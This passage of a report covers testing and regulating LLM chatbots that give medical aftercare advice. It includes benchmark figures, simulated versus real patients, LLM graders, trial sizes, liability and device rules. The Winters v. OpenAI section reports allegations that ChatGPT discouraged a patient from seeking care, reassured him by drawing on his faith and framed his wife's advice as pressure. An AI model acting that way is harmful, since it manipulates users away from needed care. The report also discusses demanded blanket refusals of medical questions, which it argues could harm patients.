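| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Topic coverage was a poor measure of how much patients learned. Qwen3-32B covered almost as much as GPT-5.4-mini, but its patients learned much less. Conversation quality was also a poor measure, because every GPT-5 model scored at least 4.87 out of 5 for responsiveness, clarity and clinical relevance.

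Every educator did worst with distrustful patients. For GPT-5.5, comprehension fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones. A fault in the simulation may explain part of this drop, since about 16% of GPT-5.5's sessions with distrustful patients ended abnormally, usually because the patient fell out of character. But even if all of those sessions had scored zero and the rest had scored 0.80, the average would be 0.67, so most of the drop must have another cause.

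The teaching was probably better than the coverage scores suggest, because the checklist includes procedures during and after the stay, and a patient treated only with medicines, like many people with heart failure, has no procedure to discuss. The comprehension questions avoid this problem, but the best score on them was still only 0.72. A more serious limitation for aftercare is that the benchmark includes only adults aged 18 to 65, which rules out the 78-year-old with heart failure, and excludes anyone with a recorded psychiatric or cognitive disorder.

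### From errors per claim to errors per patient

GPT-5.5 looked extremely safe in the claim audit. About 1 in 10,000 of its claims was dangerous advice on a matter the note did not mention, and about 2 in 10,000 dangerously contradicted the note. For MedGemma-4B, the rates were 109 and 195 per 10,000.

A system can have an error rate this low and still teach patients poorly, because the rate doesn't count omissions. A system that gave no advice at all would have a perfect safety score.

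A rate per claim also makes the risk to each patient look smaller than it is. If a conversation contains *n* claims and each has a chance *r* of being unsafe, the chance that a patient hears at least one unsafe claim is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a conversation contains 50 claims, GPT-5.5's combined error rate of 3 in 10,000 claims means that 1.5% of patients would hear at least one error. For MedGemma-4B, the figure is 79%. Both percentages assume that errors occur independently. If errors cluster in a few conversations, fewer patients will hear one.

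Even 1.5% may be too low, because the figure depends on the judge's ratings. When three physicians checked 80 claims, they confirmed harm in 17 of the 35 that the judge had rated harmful, but they also found harm in 4 of 30 that it had rated appropriate. Jang and colleagues conclude that the judge exaggerates harm more often than it misses it, and that the published rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

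That conclusion doesn't account for how few claims the judge labels harmful. The judge labels nearly all of GPT-5.5's claims safe, so missing harm in a small share of them would outweigh any number of false alarms. If just 1 in 1,000 of these claims were really harmful, the share of patients given a harmful claim would rise from 1.5% to about 6%. The rate in the sample, 4 in 30, is far higher, though the sample is tiny and the physicians often disagreed with each other about harm.

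The judge was more reliable on the other measures. Its kappa with physicians was 0.60 for topic coverage, compared with 0.69 between physicians, and 0.62 for comprehension, compared with 0.82. For whether a claim was harmful, its kappa was only 0.41, compared with 0.59. Jang and colleagues reasonably recommend using the benchmark to screen systems before testing them with people.

### Tests with real people

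*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that tests need real people. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom invented medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what kind of care each one called for and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

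| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | More often than people with a model | No significant difference from people with a model |

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, mainly because people left out important facts. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Even when a model made a correct suggestion, many people did not use it in their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

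Exam scores would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% but people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The study has clear limits. Its data come from 2024, the models are now very old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Participants were imagining their symptoms, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who is ill, but they were also calmer. The models' own advice on the level of care was right only 56% of the time, so the poor results on that measure weren't entirely due to users. The gap between a model alone and the same model used by a person is still convincing, and a hospital would need a new test to show that its own product has closed it.

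Mayo Clinic's AIVA shows a similar gap between simulated testing and real aftercare. In the earlier test with simulated questions, physicians judged 98.4% of its answers correct. When 112 surgical patients used it between March and August 2026, physicians judged it correct in 72.2% of 1,285 interactions (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*).

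The two figures are not strictly comparable, because AIVA had moved to a newer Gemini model and the physicians now counted incomplete answers, missing answers and needless emergency warnings as failures. But these are failures for a patient too, and a hospital that had relied on the 98.4% would have expected fewer of them than the physicians found.

### Why simulated patients are too easy

In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the simulated users did better than people, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. The simulated users' scores only weakly predicted people's choices, and did not predict which scenarios people would find hard to explain.

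Research outside medicine supports the same conclusion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, too uniform and too rarely frustrated or vague. This made the tested systems look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success on retail tasks changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A hospital that relied on simulated patients could therefore overlook problems affecting groups that its discharge papers already serve badly.

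Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on discharge papers in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*. They gave four summaries to 99 people online and to four models told to answer as people of a particular age, sex, ethnicity and education. All four models chose "I don't know" and "not provided" less often than people did. On factual questions about three of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always said it had found the information, while 54% to 87% of people said the summary did not provide it. A hospital that tested a leaflet only on such personas could easily miss where readers get stuck.

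But the participants were not patients, and "not provided" may sometimes have been the right answer, since some of the information was missing or ambiguous. The scoring also probably exaggerates the largest gap in the study. On the question of when to call the doctor, the model chose "all of the above", while people's choices split almost equally between fever, chest pain and shortness of breath. People could tick several boxes and each tick counted separately, so we would expect an equal split if most people ticked all three.

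The errors also varied in direction. When Sonnet 4.5 simulated people with less education, it rated the summaries as less clear than those people did, though their ratings don't prove that they understood the summaries. The results also depended on the model. On four of the factual questions for each summary, Sonnet 4.5 matched the most common human answer 24% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched it 83% of the time.

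Simulated patients are much better for finding a chatbot's faults than for proving that it has none. If the chatbot tells a simulated mother to wait until morning in an urgent case, the developer should fix it. A chatbot that passes a thousand such conversations is ready to be tested with people.

### Can a language model do the grading?

At least two physicians graded each of the 1,285 AIVA interactions, and few hospitals could keep that up. Collaco and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could do some of the grading. They gave the judge the physicians' definitions, worked examples and the approved medical guidance, and refined its instructions on 132 invented questions before applying it to the real ones.

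The judge classified 93.1% of the interactions as the physicians did, but it passed 35 of the 357 that physicians considered wrong, about one in ten. Physicians who read only the 372 interactions the judge marked as wrong would have found the other 322 failures and avoided 71% of the reading. That is a good trade-off for routine quality checks but not for emergencies, and the overall agreement does not measure how serious the 35 missed failures were.

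The judge and AIVA use the same Gemini model, so the judge may miss some of AIVA's errors. A hospital could use a judge from a different company, but it would still need to check that judge's assessments against clinicians'.

Language models used as judges can be more lenient or stricter than clinicians. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), GPT-5 rated 57.3% of a sample of answers as fully reflecting revised medical guidance, while clinicians rated 52.0% that way. AIVA's judge was slightly stricter than the physicians overall. A hospital therefore can't correct for a judge's bias with a standard adjustment. It has to compare the judge with its own clinicians on its own patients' questions, and have clinicians read a random sample of the answers the judge passes.

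### Silent running beside usual care

In silent running, the system works on real patients' messages and records, but neither the patients nor the staff caring for them see its output. For example, if a hospital's nurses already phone heart failure patients after discharge, the system could process recordings of those calls, with the patients' consent, and log when it would have raised an alarm. Researchers would then compare its alarms with the nurses' decisions and with what happened to each patient over the next two weeks.

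Testing on live patient data can reveal practical problems that invented cases do not contain. The medicine list may arrive two days after the patient gets home, or the system may flag half of all patients when the hospital has only enough nurses to call back a tenth. It also fairly tests whether the system recognises red flags when patients describe them in their own words.

Running the system silently alongside a nurse is a weaker test of conversation, because the patient is answering the nurse's questions, not the system's. It also raises an ethical problem, because researchers can't leave an alarm unread until the study ends if the system detects signs of a blood clot that the nurse missed. A clinician outside the research team should see possible emergencies promptly and be free to act, even though intervening makes it harder to compare the system with the nurse.

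### What 300 patients without harm can show

The next step is a small pilot in which patients see the advice and clinicians watch closely. Even if the advice harms none of 300 patients, the true rate of harm may be above zero, as with a clean run of test questions. If the rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 300 patients would escape harm (0.99³⁰⁰), so the pilot can't rule out a rate of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of patients approximates this upper limit.

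At a harm rate of 1%, 100 of the next 10,000 patients would be harmed. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need to see no harm in about 3,000 patients.

The shortcut works only if the researchers would have found any harm that occurred. If they cannot reach 60 of the 300 patients afterwards, only 240 count, and the limit rises to 1.25%. The missing 60 may also be the sickest. In the study by Forster and colleagues, medical care injured 19% of patients around the time of discharge, so if a pilot of 300 reports no injuries of *any* kind, the researchers probably did not ask about them.

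### How large a randomised trial must be

Only a comparison with similar patients can show whether the system improves their health, and randomisation is the most reliable way to make the groups similar. For an outcome that either happens or does not, such as readmission, the approximate number of patients in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate without the system and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power).

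Suppose the system reduces readmissions from 15% to 13.5%, a relative reduction of 10%. Detecting that reduction would take 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1168) / 0.015² ≈ 8,500 patients per arm, or 17,000 in all.

| Fall in readmission rate | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| 15% to 12% | 2,000 |
| 15% to 13.5% | 8,500 |
| 16.0% to 15.4% | 58,000 |
| 16.0% to 15.8% | 525,000 |

The last two rows use the earlier rough estimate that better advice might prevent 2 to 6 readmissions per 1,000 discharges. No hospital could run a trial large enough to detect an effect that small, and few countries would pay for one. If a trial of several hundred patients finds "no difference in readmissions", we would still know almost nothing about whether the system has an effect of this size.

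Real trials need more patients. If a tenth of them drop out, a trial that needs 8,500 patients must enrol about 9,400. Researchers may also prefer to randomise whole wards, because nurses who learn from the system will probably treat their other patients differently. Patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. If each ward has 100 patients and differences between wards account for 1% of the variation in readmission, the required number roughly doubles.

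### Choosing outcomes and comparisons

Since readmission is such an insensitive measure, a trial should also record outcomes that advice can change more directly.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Phone the patient or carer within a week and ask what she takes and what she would do about a weight gain | Asking only how well she feels she understands |
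| Medication errors | Have a pharmacist compare the tablets she is taking with a corrected list | Relying on prescription records, which do not show that she still takes amlodipine from the cupboard |
| Time to appropriate care | Count the hours from the first red flag to assessment by a suitable clinician | Starting the clock when the system notices the symptom |
| Missed emergencies | Review deaths, emergency visits and urgent admissions at every hospital, including for patients who stopped replying | Searching only the hospital's own records |
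| Clinician workload | Record time spent on alarms, call-backs and corrections, as well as time saved | Counting only the time saved |

The people who judge these outcomes should not know which patients used the system. A first trial could use comprehension as its main outcome, because that would require far fewer patients. About 385 patients per arm would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who can explain their red flags. Such a trial would be too small to establish safety, so every death and missed emergency would need individual review.

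A trial at two hospitals in western China shows that randomised tests of patient-facing chatbots are practical. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,069 people about to see a specialist. One group used a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the doctor, another used it with help from staff, and the third did not use it. The researchers compared the first two groups to test whether patients needed help using the chatbot, and found no significant difference. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes without it.

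The study's design is better than its choice of outcomes. One main outcome was consultation length, but a shorter consultation is good only if the doctor misses nothing. The others were ratings of communication and coordination. Doctors rated coordination much higher with the chatbot, but the comparison group's report gave only the patient's age and sex. An aftercare trial should compare the system with a decent alternative, such as a nurse's call, because comparing it with almost nothing would exaggerate its benefits.

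Average results can also hide harm to a smaller group. The most important groups to examine are patients over 75, those with low health literacy or memory problems, those who prefer another language, and those who depend on a carer. Researchers should choose a few groups in advance and recruit enough people from each. Detecting a difference in benefit between two groups of equal size takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall benefit as large as that difference, so most trials will be able to detect only large differences. Researchers can at least report how many people in each group never managed to use the system.

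### Retesting and monitoring after launch

A trial of 17,000 patients could take years, and the model inside the system will probably change before the trial ends. The service around the model may last longer. It includes the questions the model must ask, the rules for red flags and the nurses who respond. The trial can test that service, provided the hospital checks each new model against the old one before switching.

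The hospital should repeat the check after any change to the model, its instructions, its documents or its link to the patient record. Comparing only total scores can miss new faults. If the old and new versions each fail 10 of 200 questions, the new version may have fixed 10 old faults and introduced 10 new ones. Reviewers should compare the answers case by case, and the hospital should stop the release if the new version misses a red flag that the old one caught. After a major change, the hospital can briefly run the new version without showing patients its answers, then give it to a small number of patients first.

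The test also has to use the product that patients use. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes a comparison of 50 patient questions across two GPT versions, accessed through ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the API (the direct connection for software developers), among other routes. Each question was submitted three times under each condition. The same model can have different instructions, tools and safeguards in each product, so a good result through the API may not apply to the app on a patient's phone.

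Once the system is in use, the hospital should track how many patients complete their check-ins, how many trigger alarms and how long staff take to respond. A fall in alarms can be a sign of a fault. For example, if an update stops the system from receiving patients' weights, it will raise fewer alarms about weight gain even if just as many patients are gaining weight.

Reviewers also need to read a large random sample of the conversations that raised no alarm. If 1 in 200 contains a missed red flag, a sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including one, while a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. An LLM judge can pick out suspicious conversations for extra review, but some of the sample must stay random to catch what the judge misses. The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it suspend the system, because agreeing on a limit will be harder once staff depend on the service.

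### What a study should report

Several reporting standards already exist. TRIPOD-LLM, cited in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), covers health studies that use language models. STARD-AI, cited in *Frontier Lag* (2026), covers the accuracy of diagnostic tests that use AI, which makes it relevant to triage. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Following these checklists makes a study easier to judge but does not ensure that it is well designed.

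Readers of a study on aftercare advice most need to know the exact model version and dates, the full instructions, which records the system could read, and how many clinicians were on call to support it. They also need to know how many patients researchers approached, how many never finished, and what happened to them.

Version numbers can affect how far to trust a result. Ma and colleagues list the identifier of each model they tested. The identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers differed most from people's on the factual questions, ends in a date in October 2024, almost a year before Anthropic released that model. This may be a typing error, but it leaves readers unsure which model produced those answers.

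## Who is responsible when the advice is wrong?

Even careful testing will miss some errors, and a patient injured by one may want compensation. Suppose a 70-year-old man goes home after a bleeding stomach ulcer. His doctors have stopped apixaban, a blood thinner he took for an irregular heartbeat, until a clinic visit in two weeks, but the medicine list his aftercare system reads still includes it. On his second morning at home, he asks whether to take his usual tablets, and the system tells him to take them all. Three days later he is back in hospital with another bleed.

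| Who runs the system | Who might have to answer | What they would probably argue about |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The hospital, and any clinician who approved the answer | Whether staff took reasonable care over the list and the system |
| A vendor under contract to the hospital | The hospital, the vendor or both | Whether the hospital sent the wrong list or the software mishandled the right one |
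| A consumer company | The company | Whether the chatbot is a defective product, and whether he should have relied on it |

In a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused his injury. If a nurse forgot to update the list, the hospital is usually liable for her mistake because it employs her. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* warns that clinicians who approve AI output without using their own judgement also risk a claim, and that hospitals have a duty to supervise the tools they authorise.

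A contract between the hospital and the vendor can settle which of them pays for AI errors, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises hospitals to negotiate terms that protect them from that cost. But patients don't sign the contract, so it does not normally stop them from suing the hospital.

A patient suing a consumer company might instead claim that the chatbot was a defective product. In some forms of this claim, he would not have to prove that the company was careless. American courts have not settled whether product liability law applies to chatbots. A 2024 European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

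The patient may find it hardest to prove that the answer caused the bleed. If his printed instructions told him to stop apixaban, the defendant can argue that he already had the correct advice. If the bottle was still by his bed, he might have taken the tablet even if he had asked no one. He would need the saved conversation and a record of which medicine list the system used.

### When software counts as a medical device

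Regulators can act before anyone is injured, but mainly if the software is a medical device. In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded software that supports decisions by health professionals, provided it does not analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, and lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations.

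The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026. According to a summary by CITI Program, a training organisation, decision-support software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a medical device. Under the update, the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). That change does not cover a chatbot that gives the same recommendation directly to a patient.

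The FDA also revised its guidance on wellness products, which promote a healthy lifestyle rather than treat a disease. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises makers who want to stay in this category to avoid features that imply diagnosis, thresholds or medical management. An app that encourages people to weigh themselves could qualify, but one that tells a heart failure patient to call the clinic after a three-pound gain uses a threshold to manage a disease.

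| What the software does | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Encourages a daily walk for general fitness | Wellness product, not regulated as a device |
| Reminds a patient to take the tablets on her list | Low risk, so the FDA is unlikely to enforce device rules |
| Advises a doctor to keep apixaban stopped, and shows why | May qualify for the exclusion |
| Tells a patient to keep taking apixaban | Probably a device |

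The same model could perform all four functions, so its status depends on the purpose and the reader, not on the technology.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and advertising. Software that only stores or looks up information is generally not a device, while software that uses a patient's data to guide their treatment usually is. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires an independent assessment. The software can fall into class III, the strictest, if a wrong decision could cause death, as with decisions about a blood thinner.

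The United Kingdom's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply a similar test of purpose. But Great Britain's device classes come from older European law, and much software has been placed in the lowest class, where manufacturers can declare their own compliance. The UK regulator has long planned stricter classification. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

### What a disclaimer changes

The disclaimers on OpenAI's and Microsoft's consumer health products are evidence of the products' intended purpose, but they don't bind regulators. The FDA can also consider a product's design, advertising and distribution. Under UK guidance on software, a general disclaimer is not acceptable if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

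In court, a clear warning can help a company argue that a patient should not have relied on the answer. The warning is a weaker defence if the company could have prevented the error with a practical design change, such as having the model ask the patient whether doctors had stopped any medicines.

OpenAI sends mixed messages about using ChatGPT for medical advice. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* cites a report that the company's usage policies bar this unless a licensed professional is involved. But The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* points out that OpenAI also invites users to upload their health records. A patient who does so could reasonably expect advice about her own case.

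### Duties hospitals already have

Hospitals that use AI keep their existing duties. Federal rules require American hospitals that take Medicare patients to have a discharge planning process that treats patients and their carers as active partners. The hospital must also send the necessary medical information to whoever is responsible for follow-up care. It can use a model to draft the papers, but it must still make sure the next doctor learns, for example, that apixaban has been stopped.

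Hospitals that receive federal money must also take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care, including free language help. A 2024 federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations when accuracy is essential or the original contains technical language. Discharge instructions that list doses and warning signs surely need this review, so a ward that hands out an unchecked machine translation may break the rule even if the translation is accurate.

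No general federal rule makes hospitals tell patients that AI wrote a message. Horowitz (2026), in *States are writing their own playbook*, says states are setting their own rules while federal ones remain unclear. California's law, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to or speak with patients about clinical matters. They must tell patients that AI was used and explain how to reach a person. The AI notice must appear at the start of a letter, be spoken at the start and end of a phone call, and stay on screen throughout a chat.

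The California law does not cover messages about appointments or billing, and it exempts those that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. A doctor who edits and sends an AI draft therefore does not have to include the notice required on an automated check-in. This exemption makes sense if the doctor really checks the draft, but most physicians missed each error in the experiment with faulty drafts. A patient who does not know that AI wrote the message also has less reason to question it. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, with no similar exemption for reviewed messages.

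### Winters v. OpenAI

A case about a patient at home may lead to the first court decisions on a chatbot's medical advice. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The account below is his side, taken from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has decided whether it is true.

Winters began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. He alleges that its early answers about his health included reminders to consult a professional, but that these faded as he used it more. In June 2025 he had several dizzy spells, one while preaching. The chatbot allegedly told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in his recliner. It drew on his faith to reassure him. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin,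 it called this "not something dangerous". Within hours, on 13 July, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs.

His doctors then recommended inpatient rehabilitation, and his wife, a registered nurse, wanted him to go. According to the complaint, the chatbot encouraged him to recover at home instead and described her advice as pressure. This is the part of the case closest to aftercare.

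The chatbot was not connected to Winters's medical record. ChatGPT Health did not exist yet, and Winters had typed in his symptoms and uploaded X-rays and laboratory results himself. The case therefore cannot show whether access to his full record would have led to better advice.

The complaint also contains two accounts of the cause. Doctors reportedly concluded that the embolism developed because he had moved so little, which would make the advice to rest a cause of the clots. But they also said smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness, in which case the chatbot's main failure was to delay the diagnosis of clots he already had. Either account could support a claim, but each needs different medical evidence. OpenAI could also point out that the emergency staff who examined him after the sermon thought he was stable.

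Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, practising medicine without a licence and invasion of privacy. Besides damages, he wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- end conversations automatically when a user needs immediate medical help
- refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, in a way users cannot get around
- destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it, and delete training data drawn from its users
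- pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe.

The first two orders could do harm if OpenAI applied them crudely. Before a conversation with a patient who has chest pain ends, the chatbot needs to tell her to call an ambulance, and she may need help while she waits. A ban on every treatment question might stop a chatbot from telling the man with the ulcer to check whether he should still be taking apixaban.

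OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). He added that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February, five months before the suit.

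Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for Winters, compared the chatbot's conduct to medical malpractice in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*. The complaint itself relies on product liability and licensing laws, because malpractice law developed around licensed practitioners who have their own patients.

ArentFox Schiff reports that the court has joined Winters's case to the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes as a coordinated proceeding over GPT-4o. One San Francisco court handles the steps before trial. No ruling on Winters's claims has been reported.

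The Next Web describes the suit as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, but that depends on what counts as medical advice. The family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, had already sued OpenAI in May, alleging that ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general also sued the company. They mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims, and they cite dangerous medical advice as one example (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

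### Records that patients upload

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It protects the discharge summary in the hospital's system, but generally not a copy the patient gives to a consumer chatbot. For its consumer health feature, OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement, the contract that extends HIPAA duties to a provider's vendor.

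According to Austria, OpenAI says it does not use connected records to train models or target advertising. But its privacy notice allows it to use conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings. If the man asks why his doctors stopped apixaban after his ulcer, the conversation reveals much of what is in the record. Patients who object to this should check the training setting before they ask such questions or paste a discharge summary into a chat.

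People may read these conversations too. In a proposed class action filed in September, two users allege that outside contractors review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The court has not ruled on that allegation either.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act when a company breaks its privacy promises, as it did in 2023 against GoodRx, which agreed to pay $1.5 million for sharing customers' health information with advertising platforms. Washington State generally requires companies to get consent before collecting health data and separate consent before sharing it, and it lets consumers sue. In July, a Senate committee approved a bill that would extend privacy protections to consumer health apps, but it is not yet law.

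### Approval first, or access now?

Winters's lawyers want independent auditors to examine consumer health products before people use them. Preventing an injury is better than compensating someone for it years later. Those who oppose a pause worry about people who have a question in the middle of the night and no nurse to call. OpenAI's spokesperson warned that blaming chatbots for people's decisions could deprive people of useful tools.

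How a pause would affect patients depends on what they would do without the chatbot. Those who would call a nurse line would lose little, but even an imperfect answer might help those who would otherwise guess. The trial by Bean and colleagues gives limited support to the access argument, since people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people using their usual sources. But newer models may do better, and many of those sources are unregulated websites.

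In August the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices, and it took comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and consists partly of 26 questions (Lenz, 2026). According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper rates risk by how strongly the software directs the user and how serious the consequences of an error could be. Explaining what apixaban does would rate low for direction, while telling a patient to keep taking it would rate high on both measures. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) adds that software for patients may need tighter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors.

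This suggests letting companies offer general explanations freely but requiring evidence from real users before their products tell patients to start, stop or change a medicine, or to delay seeking help for a warning sign. Patients with nobody else to ask would keep most of the help they now get, and scrutiny would focus on the answers most likely to injure them.

The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That exchange suits hospitals better than consumer companies. A hospital can find out that the man came back with a second bleed and compare his chart with the advice he received. A consumer company may see only that he stopped writing. If he has connected his medical record, the company could check it for the readmission,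 but it would first need his permission to use the record that way.
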